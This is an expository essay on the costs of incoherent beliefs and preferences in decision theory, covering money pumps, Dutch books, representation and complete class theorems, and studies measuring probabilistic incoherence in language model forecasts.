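# The costs of incoherence: sure loss, dominated choices, money pumps and exploitation

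## Preferences, degrees of belief and what counts as incoherent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. Its standard version, expected utility theory, requires those beliefs and desires to fit together, which has little to do with whether they are true or decent. An agent whose beliefs and desires do not fit together is *incoherent*. Since Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, philosophers, statisticians and economists have tried to show that incoherence costs the agent something. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), by the philosopher Adam Bales, sets out how people have more recently used such arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. But these writers do not all mean the same thing by "cost".

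*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, gives the example of a job candidate in 1955 with three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because the title is grander and the salary only slightly lower, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays much more than A, so the candidate prefers C to A. The objection to these preferences is that a candidate who pays the dean a little for each preferred swap can go from A to C to B and back to A, ending up with the original contract and less money.

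The other agent has a credence (a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1) of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. She thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. The complaint against her is that she will spend $1.20 on two tickets that together pay exactly $1 in any weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the same case with credences of 0.51, where the loss is two cents.

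Both agents lose money, but for different reasons. The candidate's fault lies in his preferences, and he may be certain of every fact about the three jobs. The bettor has an ordinary preference for more money over less, and her fault lies in her beliefs. The candidate loses through a series of swaps, so he might foresee the last one and refuse the first, whereas the bettor can buy both her tickets in the same minute. The candidate's loss is also relative to the contract he already held, while the bettor loses money on the bets themselves, whatever the outcome.

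### Preference, credence and expected utility

The basic relation between two options is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if they weakly prefer X to Y but not Y to X. They are indifferent if they weakly prefer each option to the other. If they weakly prefer neither, they have what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. His example is a person who cannot compare an apple with an orange. Making one option slightly worse can distinguish a gap from indifference. A person who is indifferent will prefer the orange once the apple costs a penny, but a person with a gap may still be unable to compare the two.

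Authors disagree about what a preference is. Many economists treat it as a disposition to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) says that on this reading preferences have no gaps, since an agent facing two options must end up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent can lack a judgement. The economists' argument seems a little quick, because the penny test is itself a test of behaviour, and an agent's choices could reveal a gap as well as anything else could.

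The rules for credences are the axioms of probability. No credence may be negative, and anything certain has a credence of 1. When two things cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other will happen is the sum of the credences in each. Rain and no rain exclude each other and one of them must occur, so the bettor's credences in them should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

Expected utility joins the two kinds of attitude. A *state of the world* is a way things might turn out that the agent does not control, such as rain. An act yields an outcome in each state, and a *utility* is a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

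EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in the state, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what the act yields there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. Let getting wet have utility 0, staying dry while lugging an umbrella 5, and staying dry with free hands 10. With credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So one should take it.

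The size of the gaps between utilities matters as well as their order. If the utilities are changed to 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4 for taking it. The credences also matter, both for which option wins and for how much each option is worth. In the original problem, taking the umbrella is worth 5 in either weather, but the bettor with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 values it at 6, because her credences add up to 1.2 and so her weighted sum is not an average.

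Theorists represent a series of choices with a *decision tree*, a set of branching paths with a square where the agent chooses and a circle where chance decides. A *plan* specifies what to choose at each choice point that the agent can reach by following it. Ulysses, sailing towards the sirens, can have his crew tie him to the mast, or he can sail free and choose later between staying on their island and going home. He likes the plan of sailing free and then going home best, but he predicts that he will not carry it out once he hears the singing. This raises the question of whether the plan still counts as one he could have followed, which does not arise in a simple table of acts and states.

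### The four axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published conditions under which an agent's preferences look as though a utility function lay behind them. Their options are lotteries, meaning outcomes with a probability attached to each; a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. Let X*p*Y be the lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Y otherwise. In a common modern version the axioms are:

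1. Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The person who cannot compare the apple with the orange breaks it.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The job candidate breaks it.
3. Independence: if X ≻ Y, then X*p*Z ≻ Y*p*Z for any Z and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Someone breaks it who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.
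4. Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that X*p*Z ≻ Y ≻ X*q*Z. Someone breaks it who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not run any risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

In the independence example, mixing each option with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing turns the sure million into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the even chance of $3 million into a one-in-three chance of $3 million (half of two thirds). Both options were mixed with the same thing, so by independence the person's preference should have stayed the same. But the person has a reason for switching, because gambling adds a risk of getting nothing when the alternative is a guaranteed million, while in the other pair both options carry that risk.

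None of the four axioms is beyond dispute. Completeness requires an agent to be able to rank any two options, but it is not obvious that a sane agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Continuity may be more plausible than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who swear they would never risk their lives for $10 will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

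### What a representation theorem establishes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. Such a result is called a *representation theorem*.

An example with three holidays shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to the agent as Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets utility 3/4. Independence allows the lottery to replace Bangkok wherever Bangkok is a prize, so a coin toss between Bangkok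 and Amsterdam is equivalent to a 3/8 chance of Cardiff. Every lottery over the three cities can be reduced in this way to some chance of Cardiff, and the agent prefers the bigger chance. That chance is the lottery's expected utility. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Assigning 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff would have put Bangkok at 4 and represented the same preferences.

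Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from an agent's preferences among acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, for example, presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage's axioms include completeness, transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which is related to independence. Under this principle, an agent's preference between two acts should not depend on the states in which both yield the same outcome. Savage showed that preferences meeting all his axioms determine exactly one probability function and a utility function (fixed apart from the choice of scale) whose expected utilities match the agent's ranking of acts.

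Neither proof involves selling the agent anything or an option that leaves it poorer. The theorems connect a list of axioms to a form of description. For the job candidate, von Neumann and Morgenstern's result implies only that no utility function fits, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. It takes a further argument to show that the dean can take all the candidate's money. One of Savage's axioms illustrates the difference between violating an axiom and being open to loss. It requires that the agent not be indifferent between all acts, and Savage needed it for the mathematics. An agent indifferent to everything would violate that axiom, but nobody could take anything from it that it would mind losing.

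Even as a description of the agent, the representation is less informative than it appears. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a cash machine can be represented as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but this does not make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem still assigns Holmes his old credences and utilities, though they no longer describe his mind. So an agent might have incoherent credences, like the bettor's, and still have preferences that satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The theorem would then assign her coherent probabilities that she does not have.

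A defender of the axioms therefore needs some other reason to accept them, and it need not be a cost of violating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) mentions the view that each axiom is an obvious constraint, and the philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. Anyone who does appeal to costs needs a separate premise linking them to violations. Bales uses the theorem to get from the axioms to behaviour that looks like expected-utility maximisation, and states separately the premise that anyone who violates an axiom is open to trades that guarantee a loss. He rejects that premise because nobody has produced a sure-loss argument for continuity.

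### Four names for a cost

It might not matter much which cost one has in mind. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who doubts that these arguments show how advanced AI will behave, took roughly this view in 2023. Thornley treats "dominated", "exploited", "money-pumped" and "Dutch-booked" as names for roughly the same phenomenon, in which an agent follows a strategy that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. If the agent's loss is also someone else's gain, the agent has been exploited, money-pumped or Dutch-booked (sold a set of bets like the bettor's two tickets).

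Standard works also use these terms without distinguishing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's explanation of what is wrong with intransitive preferences moves within a paragraph from "sure losses" to "choosing a dominated option". But writers differ on what counts as exploitation. Bales calls an agent exploitable if a series of trades would leave it with a guaranteed loss, whether or not anybody profits. Gustafsson thinks it matters who profits, and he separates the worry about giving an exploiter something for nothing from the worry about merely making a sequence of choices that turns out less preferred than another.

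The definitions below keep the costs apart.

| Cost | Definition | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss | A net loss in every possible state of the world | Making no bet or trade |
| Domination | An option is strictly dominated if one particular available alternative is better in every state, and weakly dominated if that alternative is better in some state and worse in none. A plan is dominated if its result is certainly inferior, in something the agent cares about, to that of another available plan, and better in nothing | That one alternative |
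| Money pump | A series of offers, known in advance, through which an agent pays for something it could have kept free | Refusing every offer |
| Exploitation | A gain that another party makes at the agent's expense | No dealings between the two |

If Thornley is right, an agent that incurs one of these costs should more or less incur the others, except that they may differ in who gains. The definitions give some reason to doubt this. An agent can choose a dominated option without suffering a sure loss, because the option may leave it richer than it was even though another available option would have left it richer still. How often an agent incurs one cost without another, and whether that matters, depends on what each formal result proves.

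## Sure loss: bets that lose whatever happens

The bettor with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain spends $1.20 on her two tickets and collects $1. She ends up 20 cents poorer in either case, and whoever sold her the tickets needed no forecast to bring this about. Her options look like this:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy both tickets | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Buy only the rain ticket | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
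| Buy only the dry ticket | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 |

A sure loss is therefore a case of strict domination in which the better alternative is always to decline every bet. Buying both tickets leaves her 20 cents worse off than declining, whether or not it rains. Buying only the rain ticket is not a sure loss, because she gains 40 cents if it rains.

### De Finetti's theorem and the size of the loss

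In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that the bettor's problem is a general one. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a $1 ticket on any of finitely many events, whose logical relations are known, at a price equal to her credence in that event. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a version of the result in which her credences fit some probability distribution if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

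For each probability axiom, a bettor who violates it can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose she trades tickets that pay $1 if some event happens. If her price for a ticket is negative, she will pay someone to take it and may also have to pay out on it. If she prices a ticket on something certain at 90 cents, she will sell it for 90 cents and then owe $1. Exploiting a violation of additivity takes more than one bet. Suppose her credence is 0.3 that one horse will win a race, 0.3 that a second horse will, and only 0.5 that one or the other will. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each horse for 30 cents and buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays if either wins. She is now 10 cents down and can't recover it, because she owes whatever she collects on her own tickets to the holder of the one she sold.

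Conversely, if an agent's credences obey the probability axioms, no finite package of bets at matching prices can guarantee the agent a loss. John Kemeny proved this in 1955, as did Lehman (1955) independently in *On Confirmation and Rational Betting*. Lehman took the term "dutch book" from professional bookmakers. For such an agent, each bet at a matching price has an expected value of zero, and so does any finite package of these bets. A package that lost in every state would have a negative expected value, so no such package exists.

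The argument needs this converse. Alan Hájek (2008), in a handbook chapter also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that everyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, but that this is no reason to follow the rule, because people who follow it will die too.

Andrews and Sarkar also give a formula for how much a bettor can take from an incoherent agent. Let *p*ᵢ be her credence in event *i*. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in state *j* and 0 otherwise. Let *b*ᵢ be the bettor's stake on event *i*, with a negative number for a bet against it. The largest profit that the bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake is

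ℓ(*p*) = max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

So the bettor picks the stakes whose worst result is best. Against the rain bettor, that means staking 50 cents against rain and 50 cents against no rain. He loses 20 cents on one bet, wins 30 on the other, and makes 10 cents per dollar of stake in any weather. (Her 20-cent loss came from two $1 tickets, so the rate is the same.)

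The same number has a second description, which mathematicians call the dual:

ℓ(*p*) = min over coherent *q* of [ max over *i* of |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ| ].

This is the largest gap between the agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones. For the rain bettor, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, and both gaps are 0.10.

To see why the two numbers agree, take any coherent credences *q* and average the bettor's profit over the states, using the probabilities behind *q*. The average is Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ), which cannot exceed the largest gap between *q*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ, since the stakes add up to at most 1. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average, so the largest gap for each coherent *q* is an upper limit on what the bettor can guarantee. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that some set of stakes reaches the lowest of these limits.

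The formula measures distance from coherence, which has no fixed connection with distance from the truth. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%. Nobody could make a Dutch book against him, but many people would expect to win money by betting against him.

### Bets that can lose and cannot win

An agent can satisfy de Finetti's condition and still accept a bet that looks foolish. Suppose she has a credence of 0 that a tossed coin will land on its edge. Her price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does is $0, so she will give one away. She will almost certainly break even, but she will owe $1 if the coin lands on its edge, and she cannot gain anything.

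In the 1950s Abner Shimony and Kemeny proposed a stricter standard that forbids such bets. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) gives Shimony's definition, under which a set of betting rates fails if, for some choice of stakes, the agent cannot gain in any possible outcome and loses in at least one. Kemeny called the standard strict fairness, but it is now usually called strict coherence. In the terms of the earlier table of costs, it treats being weakly dominated by declining every bet as a fault.

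Strict coherence requires that credences satisfy the probability axioms and that nothing possible has a credence of 0. With finitely many events, meeting these requirements is also enough to rule out packages of bets that can lose but can't win. A package at fair prices has an expected value of zero, so if every state has positive credence, a loss in one state requires a gain in another.

Hájek argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that strict coherence is untenable. It does face two problems. A dart could hit any of uncountably many points on a board, and they cannot all have positive credence. Also, an agent who becomes certain of something drops her credence in its falsehood to 0, even if its falsehood was possible. De Finetti's weaker standard allows credence 0 in both cases, which is a good reason to distinguish the two standards.

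### A book against changing one's mind badly

The theorems so far concern credences that an agent holds at one time. The most widely accepted rule for changing credences is conditionalization. Under this rule, an agent who learns only *E* changes her credence in *A* to her old credence in *A* given *E*, which is Cr(*A* and *E*) / Cr(*E*). David Lewis constructed a Dutch book against agents who plan to update in some other way, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973.

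Take a new agent whose credences at noon are perfectly coherent. She has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow, 0.5 that the barometer will fall by evening, and 0.4 that the barometer will fall and it will rain. Her credence in rain given a fall is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. But she plans to ignore the barometer and stay at 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this sells her three tickets at noon, all at prices that she considers fair:

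- for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains;
- for 40 cents, a ticket that pays 80 cents if the barometer does not fall;
- for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the barometer falls.

She has spent 90 cents. If the barometer does not fall, she collects 80 cents and loses 10. If it falls, she collects 20 cents, and the bookmaker then buys from her, at her evening price of 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Anything she owes on that ticket is covered by what she collects on the one from noon. She has therefore received 80 cents after spending 90, and again loses 10. In general, the loss is the difference between the conditional credence and the planned one, multiplied by the credence in *E*. Here that is (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 cents.

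This result supports a narrower rule than "always conditionalize". Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several limits. The bookmaker has to know at noon which way the agent will depart from the rule, so he has no strategy against someone who has no plan and ends up with a different credence. The agent must also be sure to learn one of a set of possibilities that exclude one another and cover every case, here that the barometer fell or that it did not. J. Dimitri Gallow showed in 2019 that if the possibilities overlap, a bookmaker can sometimes make a book against an agent who does conditionalize.

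*A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) discusses the philosopher Patrick Maher's objection that the agent will foresee the Dutch book. In the barometer case, she can add her evening sale to her noon purchases, see that she will lose 10 cents either way, and refuse to start. The rain bettor could also add up her two tickets, but she would not have to predict her own later behaviour to do so.

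### From the theorem to a charge of irrationality

Nobody in this debate disputes de Finetti's mathematics. But to conclude that the rain bettor is irrational, we also have to assume that her credences set the prices at which she will bet, that she will accept together any bets she would accept separately, and that she cannot decline to bet.

People's credences fairly often differ from the prices they would pay for bets. Hájek adapts a case in which you think it unlikely that you would ever know the CIA was spying on you, given that it was. You might still pay a lot for a bet that you will know, called off unless the spying comes to light, because you will know by the time anyone can settle it. In Vineberg's example, someone must post odds on a statement that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. A credence of 0.5 seems to reflect her evidence,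 but posting 0.5 guarantees that she can be made to lose whatever happens, while posting 0 or 1 at least gives her a chance of being right.

A more basic problem is that the rain bettor may not be willing to pay 60 cents for the rain ticket. Suppose she works out its expected value at that price using both of her credences. She would gain 40 cents with credence 0.6 and lose 60 cents with credence 0.6, which comes to 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12. She would break even at 50 cents, and the same goes for the dry ticket. At that price the two tickets together cost $1 and pay $1, so she loses nothing even though her credences are incoherent.

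She arrives at 60 cents only if she treats her credence in losing as 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, but it is 0.6. Brian Hedden drew attention to this assumption in 2013 under the name Negation Coherence. Vineberg notes that it is a significant part of what the argument was supposed to prove. An agent who prices each ticket only by her credence in the event it pays on does lose money, but her credences alone don't imply that she prices tickets this way.

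The assumption about combining bets, which philosophers call the package principle, matters wherever a book needs more than one bet, as the book for additivity does. Vineberg imagines a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets for a chance to win enough to buy a newspaper, but he would not accept both and risk walking home. Placing one bet can also change the chance of winning another. In Hájek's example, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes her good mood less likely.

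Packages of infinitely many bets are even more of a problem. Hájek reports a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden. Each piece is worth taking whatever else she takes, but taking all of them leaves her much worse off. The Dutch book for countable additivity, which extends the additivity axiom to infinitely many events, requires infinitely many bets, so the puzzle counts against it.

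A defender can answer the bus case by setting the stakes in utility instead of dollars. Hájek replies that utilities are usually defined through a representation theorem, which already provides an argument for coherent credences without any bets.

The rain bettor can also turn the tickets down. Hájek compares the threat of a bookmaker to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which you face only if you go there and which is hardly a reason to stay away unless you think it likely. Someone might also buy both tickets from her for $1.20, giving her a sure gain of 20 cents. Hájek replies that coherent agents can have sure gains too, since they also accept bets at better than fair prices, while only incoherent agents are open to sure losses. This restores the asymmetry between them, but the bettor can still refuse the bets. She should certainly post coherent prices if she has to post prices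 and let an opponent pick the bets, but most people are never in that position.

### The loss as a symptom

Many philosophers respond that the Dutch book matters because it reveals an inconsistency, not because the bettor loses money, a reading that goes back to Frank Ramsey. Together, the two rain tickets pay $1 whether or not it rains. The bettor values them at $1.20 when they are offered one by one and at $1 when they are described as a pair, so her valuation depends on how they are presented. If she declined to bet, she would save her money, but her valuations would still be inconsistent.

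Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, tries to make the argument independent of behaviour altogether. He assumes only that a credence sanctions certain bets as fair, whether or not the agent would take them. Incoherent credences then sanction a set of bets as fair when it cannot be, and the defect is supposed to lie in the beliefs themselves.

Maher objected in 1997 that arguments of this kind beg the question against their most important opponents, people who reject the probability axioms. The rain bettor has a credence of 0.6 in rain, but she also has a credence of 0.6 in no rain, and someone who rejects the axioms has no reason to grant that the first credence alone sanctions a price of 60 cents. Christensen later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. Vineberg replies that the fault then lies in the combination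 of beliefs and preferences, so it does not carry over to agents who want other things. She accepts a more modest conclusion, that incoherence is a defect in how an agent evaluates options, given idealizing assumptions about how credences and evaluations connect. That seems about right, though it is much weaker than the claim that incoherent agents lose money.

On either reading, the theorem does not constrain what the agent wants. The job candidate's credences may be coherent, in which case the converse theorem shows that no finite set of bets at matching prices can guarantee him a loss. The dean would need some other method to exploit him. De Finetti's result can therefore support the probabilities in expected utility theory, but it gives no reason to have complete or transitive preferences, or to obey independence.

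### Sure losses in language models

Andrews and Sarkar used the formula for guaranteed profit to test 15 language models. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. They gave each model the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. In the basic version, they asked about each event in a separate session, without showing the model its other answers. With all the variations, the experiment included 365,100 elicitations.

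In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two narrow ranges add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who bought a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sold a third of a ticket on the wide range would make about 1.1 cents per dollar of stake, whatever the stock did.

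Average profit per unit of stake ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to about 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. By the dual formula, Mistral's average means that its answers were typically about 20 percentage points from coherence on at least one event, about twice as far as the rain bettor's. Even the lowest average was about 40 times what rounding could produce.

Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings were still close, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The certain forecaster of 150% gains shows that the rankings can differ, so the correlation applies only to these models on this task. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

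Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody can trade at these prices, and no model lost money. The profits measure inconsistency, so the experiment fits the symptom reading better than the literal one. It is also unclear whether the inconsistency comes from the model or from how it is questioned. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence nearly vanished when it answered all 14 questions in one query, and rose when the person asking added an irrelevant note, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

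Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with questions about future events. When three models were questioned in separate chats, their answers broke basic probability rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the models can apply the rules when the dialogue includes their earlier answers. Prices that a bookmaker collects from separate chats may therefore be more like prices from many bettors than from one.

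In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) call a model coherent over time if its current prediction equals the average of its possible predictions after the next update, weighted by the probability it gives each. Suppose a model now gives rain a probability of 0.6, but gives equal probability to its next prediction being 0.7 or 0.3. The average of those is 0.5, which differs from the current prediction by a gap *D* of 0.1. If the model must always be able to cover its possible losses, the largest sure loss is *D*/(1 + *D*) of its initial wealth, or about 9% here.

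This condition is weaker than conditionalization. The agent who ignores the barometer satisfies it, because her credence in rain is 0.6 now and will still be 0.6 this evening. Lewis's bookmaker can guarantee her a loss by using a bet on rain and a falling barometer together, but the betting protocol of Reason and colleagues doesn't include such a bet.

Their practical measure of incoherence is the squared distance between current and expected future predictions, divided by the spread of the predictions after updating. They applied it to models of tabular data and found that accurate models were not always coherent. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network for such data, predicted best on seven of the eight datasets. But on all five classification datasets, its ratio was at least ten times that of the full Laplace approximation, which was generally less accurate.

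They also tested whether incoherence does harm when no bookmaker is involved. A model that chooses which data to collect next can use any of several formulas, which all agree if the model is coherent. For eight approximate models, two of these formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions. The harm from a disagreement depended on the model's accuracy and was uncorrelated with the ratio. In a simpler regression task, an incoherent model collected worse data than random selection would have when it used one formula, but came close to the performance of exact Bayesian updating when it used the other.

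## Dominated options: another choice does better in every case

Someone who takes a guaranteed $5 when she could have taken a guaranteed $10 has chosen a strictly dominated option, because the $10 was better in every state. She has not suffered a sure loss, since she is $5 richer. A sure loss can also occur without a dominated choice. Someone who must pay a fine of either $5 or $10, and pays the $5, is certain to lose money, but his choice is not dominated because the only alternative was worse.

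Incoherent credences can lead an agent to choose a dominated option without losing anything. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to expected utility, gives an example in which an agent can trade her one apple for an offer that pays 1.1 apples if a coin lands heads, 1.1 if it lands tails, and 1.1 if anything else happens. If her credences in the three outcomes add up to only 0.9, she values the offer at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 apples and turns it down. She keeps her apple, but accepting would have given her 1.1 apples in every case.

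### Strict, weak and mixed domination

We can write an option as a list of utilities, one for each state, so (3, 0) has utility 3 in the first state and 0 in the second. The option (2, 2) strictly dominates (1, 1) but only weakly dominates (2, 1), because both give 2 in the first state. Choosing (2, 1) over (2, 2) loses utility only if the second state occurs, so an agent who is certain of the first state might not care which it gets.

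Economists usually count random mixtures of options among the alternatives. In *The comparative statics of dominance*, for example, Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) call an option undominated only if no mixture beats it. This matters when an agent must choose among A = (3, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (1, 1). Let *p* be the probability of the first state.

| | First state | Second state | Expected utility |
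|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3*p* |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3(1 − *p*) |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B on the toss of a fair coin | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, since each does worse than C in one state. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected 1.5 in both states, so the mixture strictly dominates C. C is also not the best choice at any probability *p*, because A beats it whenever *p* is above 1/3 and B beats it whenever *p* is below 2/3, which together cover every value of *p*.

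Now replace C with (2, 2). A mixture that gives A with probability *q* yields (3*q*, 3 − 3*q*). These numbers add up to 3, so they can't both be above 2, and no mixture dominates C any more. C is now also a best choice for any probability *p* from 1/3 to 2/3.

*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) gives a case in which people might choose an option that is beaten only by choosing at random between the others. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones. Another holds 100 white and black balls in unknown proportions. You can bet on drawing white from the first urn, white from the second or black from the second, all for the same prize. Many people dislike unknown odds and might take the first bet, which has a 49% chance of winning. Neither of the other bets is better for every possible mix of balls in the second urn. But as Howard Raiffa pointed out in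 1961, you can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn, which gives you a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix.

### The theorem and its proof

In each of these cases, an option that no mixture dominates is also best for some probabilities. More generally, in any problem with finitely many options and states, an option maximises expected utility for some probabilities over the states if and only if no mixture strictly dominates it. These probabilities can all be positive if and only if no mixture even weakly dominates the option.

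The statistician Abraham Wald found a result of this kind in the 1940s. He compared procedures for making decisions from data by their risk, the expected loss for each possible truth. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered the class of all procedures that minimise average risk for some probabilities over the possible truths. He showed that, under some weak conditions, for any procedure outside this class there is one inside it whose risk is no higher whatever the truth is. A statistician therefore never needs to look outside the class, which is why such results are called complete class theorems. David Pearce proved the version for games in 1984, with an opponent's moves in place of the possible truths. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls the strict version the Wald-Pearce lemma.

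One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a mixture is better than C in every state, it has a higher expected utility than C whatever the probabilities of the states. The mixture's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the options in it, so at least one of those options must also have a higher expected utility than C. So no probabilities make C the best choice.

For the other half, with two states, plot each option as a point, with its utility in the first state on the horizontal axis and its utility in the second on the vertical. The options and all their mixtures fill a polygon. The points that are better than C in both states make up the region above and to the right of C. If no mixture strictly dominates C, this region and the polygon do not overlap. Both shapes are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of the shape never leaves it, and it is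 always possible to draw a straight line between two convex shapes that do not overlap. The line has to pass through C, which belongs to the polygon and is also the corner of the other region. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region of better points. So it slopes downwards, or is level or vertical, and its equation has the form

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = constant, with *p* from 0 to 1.

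That is a line of equal expected utility for an agent who gives the first state probability *p*. The whole polygon lies on the line or on its lower side, so no option has a higher expected utility than C. When C is (2, 2), there is one such line for each *p* from 1/3 to 2/3. When C is (1, 1), the edge of the polygon from A to B passes above and to the right of C, so no such line exists.

The economist Douglas Bernheim, who published the result independently in 1984, used a geometric proof of this sort, according to *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024). Pearce used the minimax theorem, which also gave the largest guaranteed profit from a Dutch book. Against C = (1, 1), a mixture can guarantee a gain of at most 0.5. The probabilities that make C look best are 1/2 and 1/2, and even then A and B are each better by 0.5. The minimax theorem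 implies that these two numbers are always equal. So if some probabilities reduce the best alternative's advantage to zero, no mixture can guarantee more than zero, and the reverse is also true.

The condition about positive probabilities is needed because an agent certain of the first state can choose (2, 1) over (2, 2) and still maximise expected utility. Any positive probability for the second state makes (2, 2) better. This half of the theorem does need the problem to be finite. Suppose the options are all the points on a quarter of a circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Nothing weakly dominates (1, 0), since every other point is worse in the first state. But (1, 0) is the best choice only for someone certain of the first state, because the circle is vertical there and moving slightly along it barely lowers utility in that state.

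### Without the coin

If the agent cannot randomise, only the easy half of the theorem holds. An option that is best for some probabilities still can't be strictly dominated by another option. But C = (1, 1) is now undominated, even though no probabilities make it best. So an agent could violate expected utility theory without ever choosing an option that a single alternative beats in every case.

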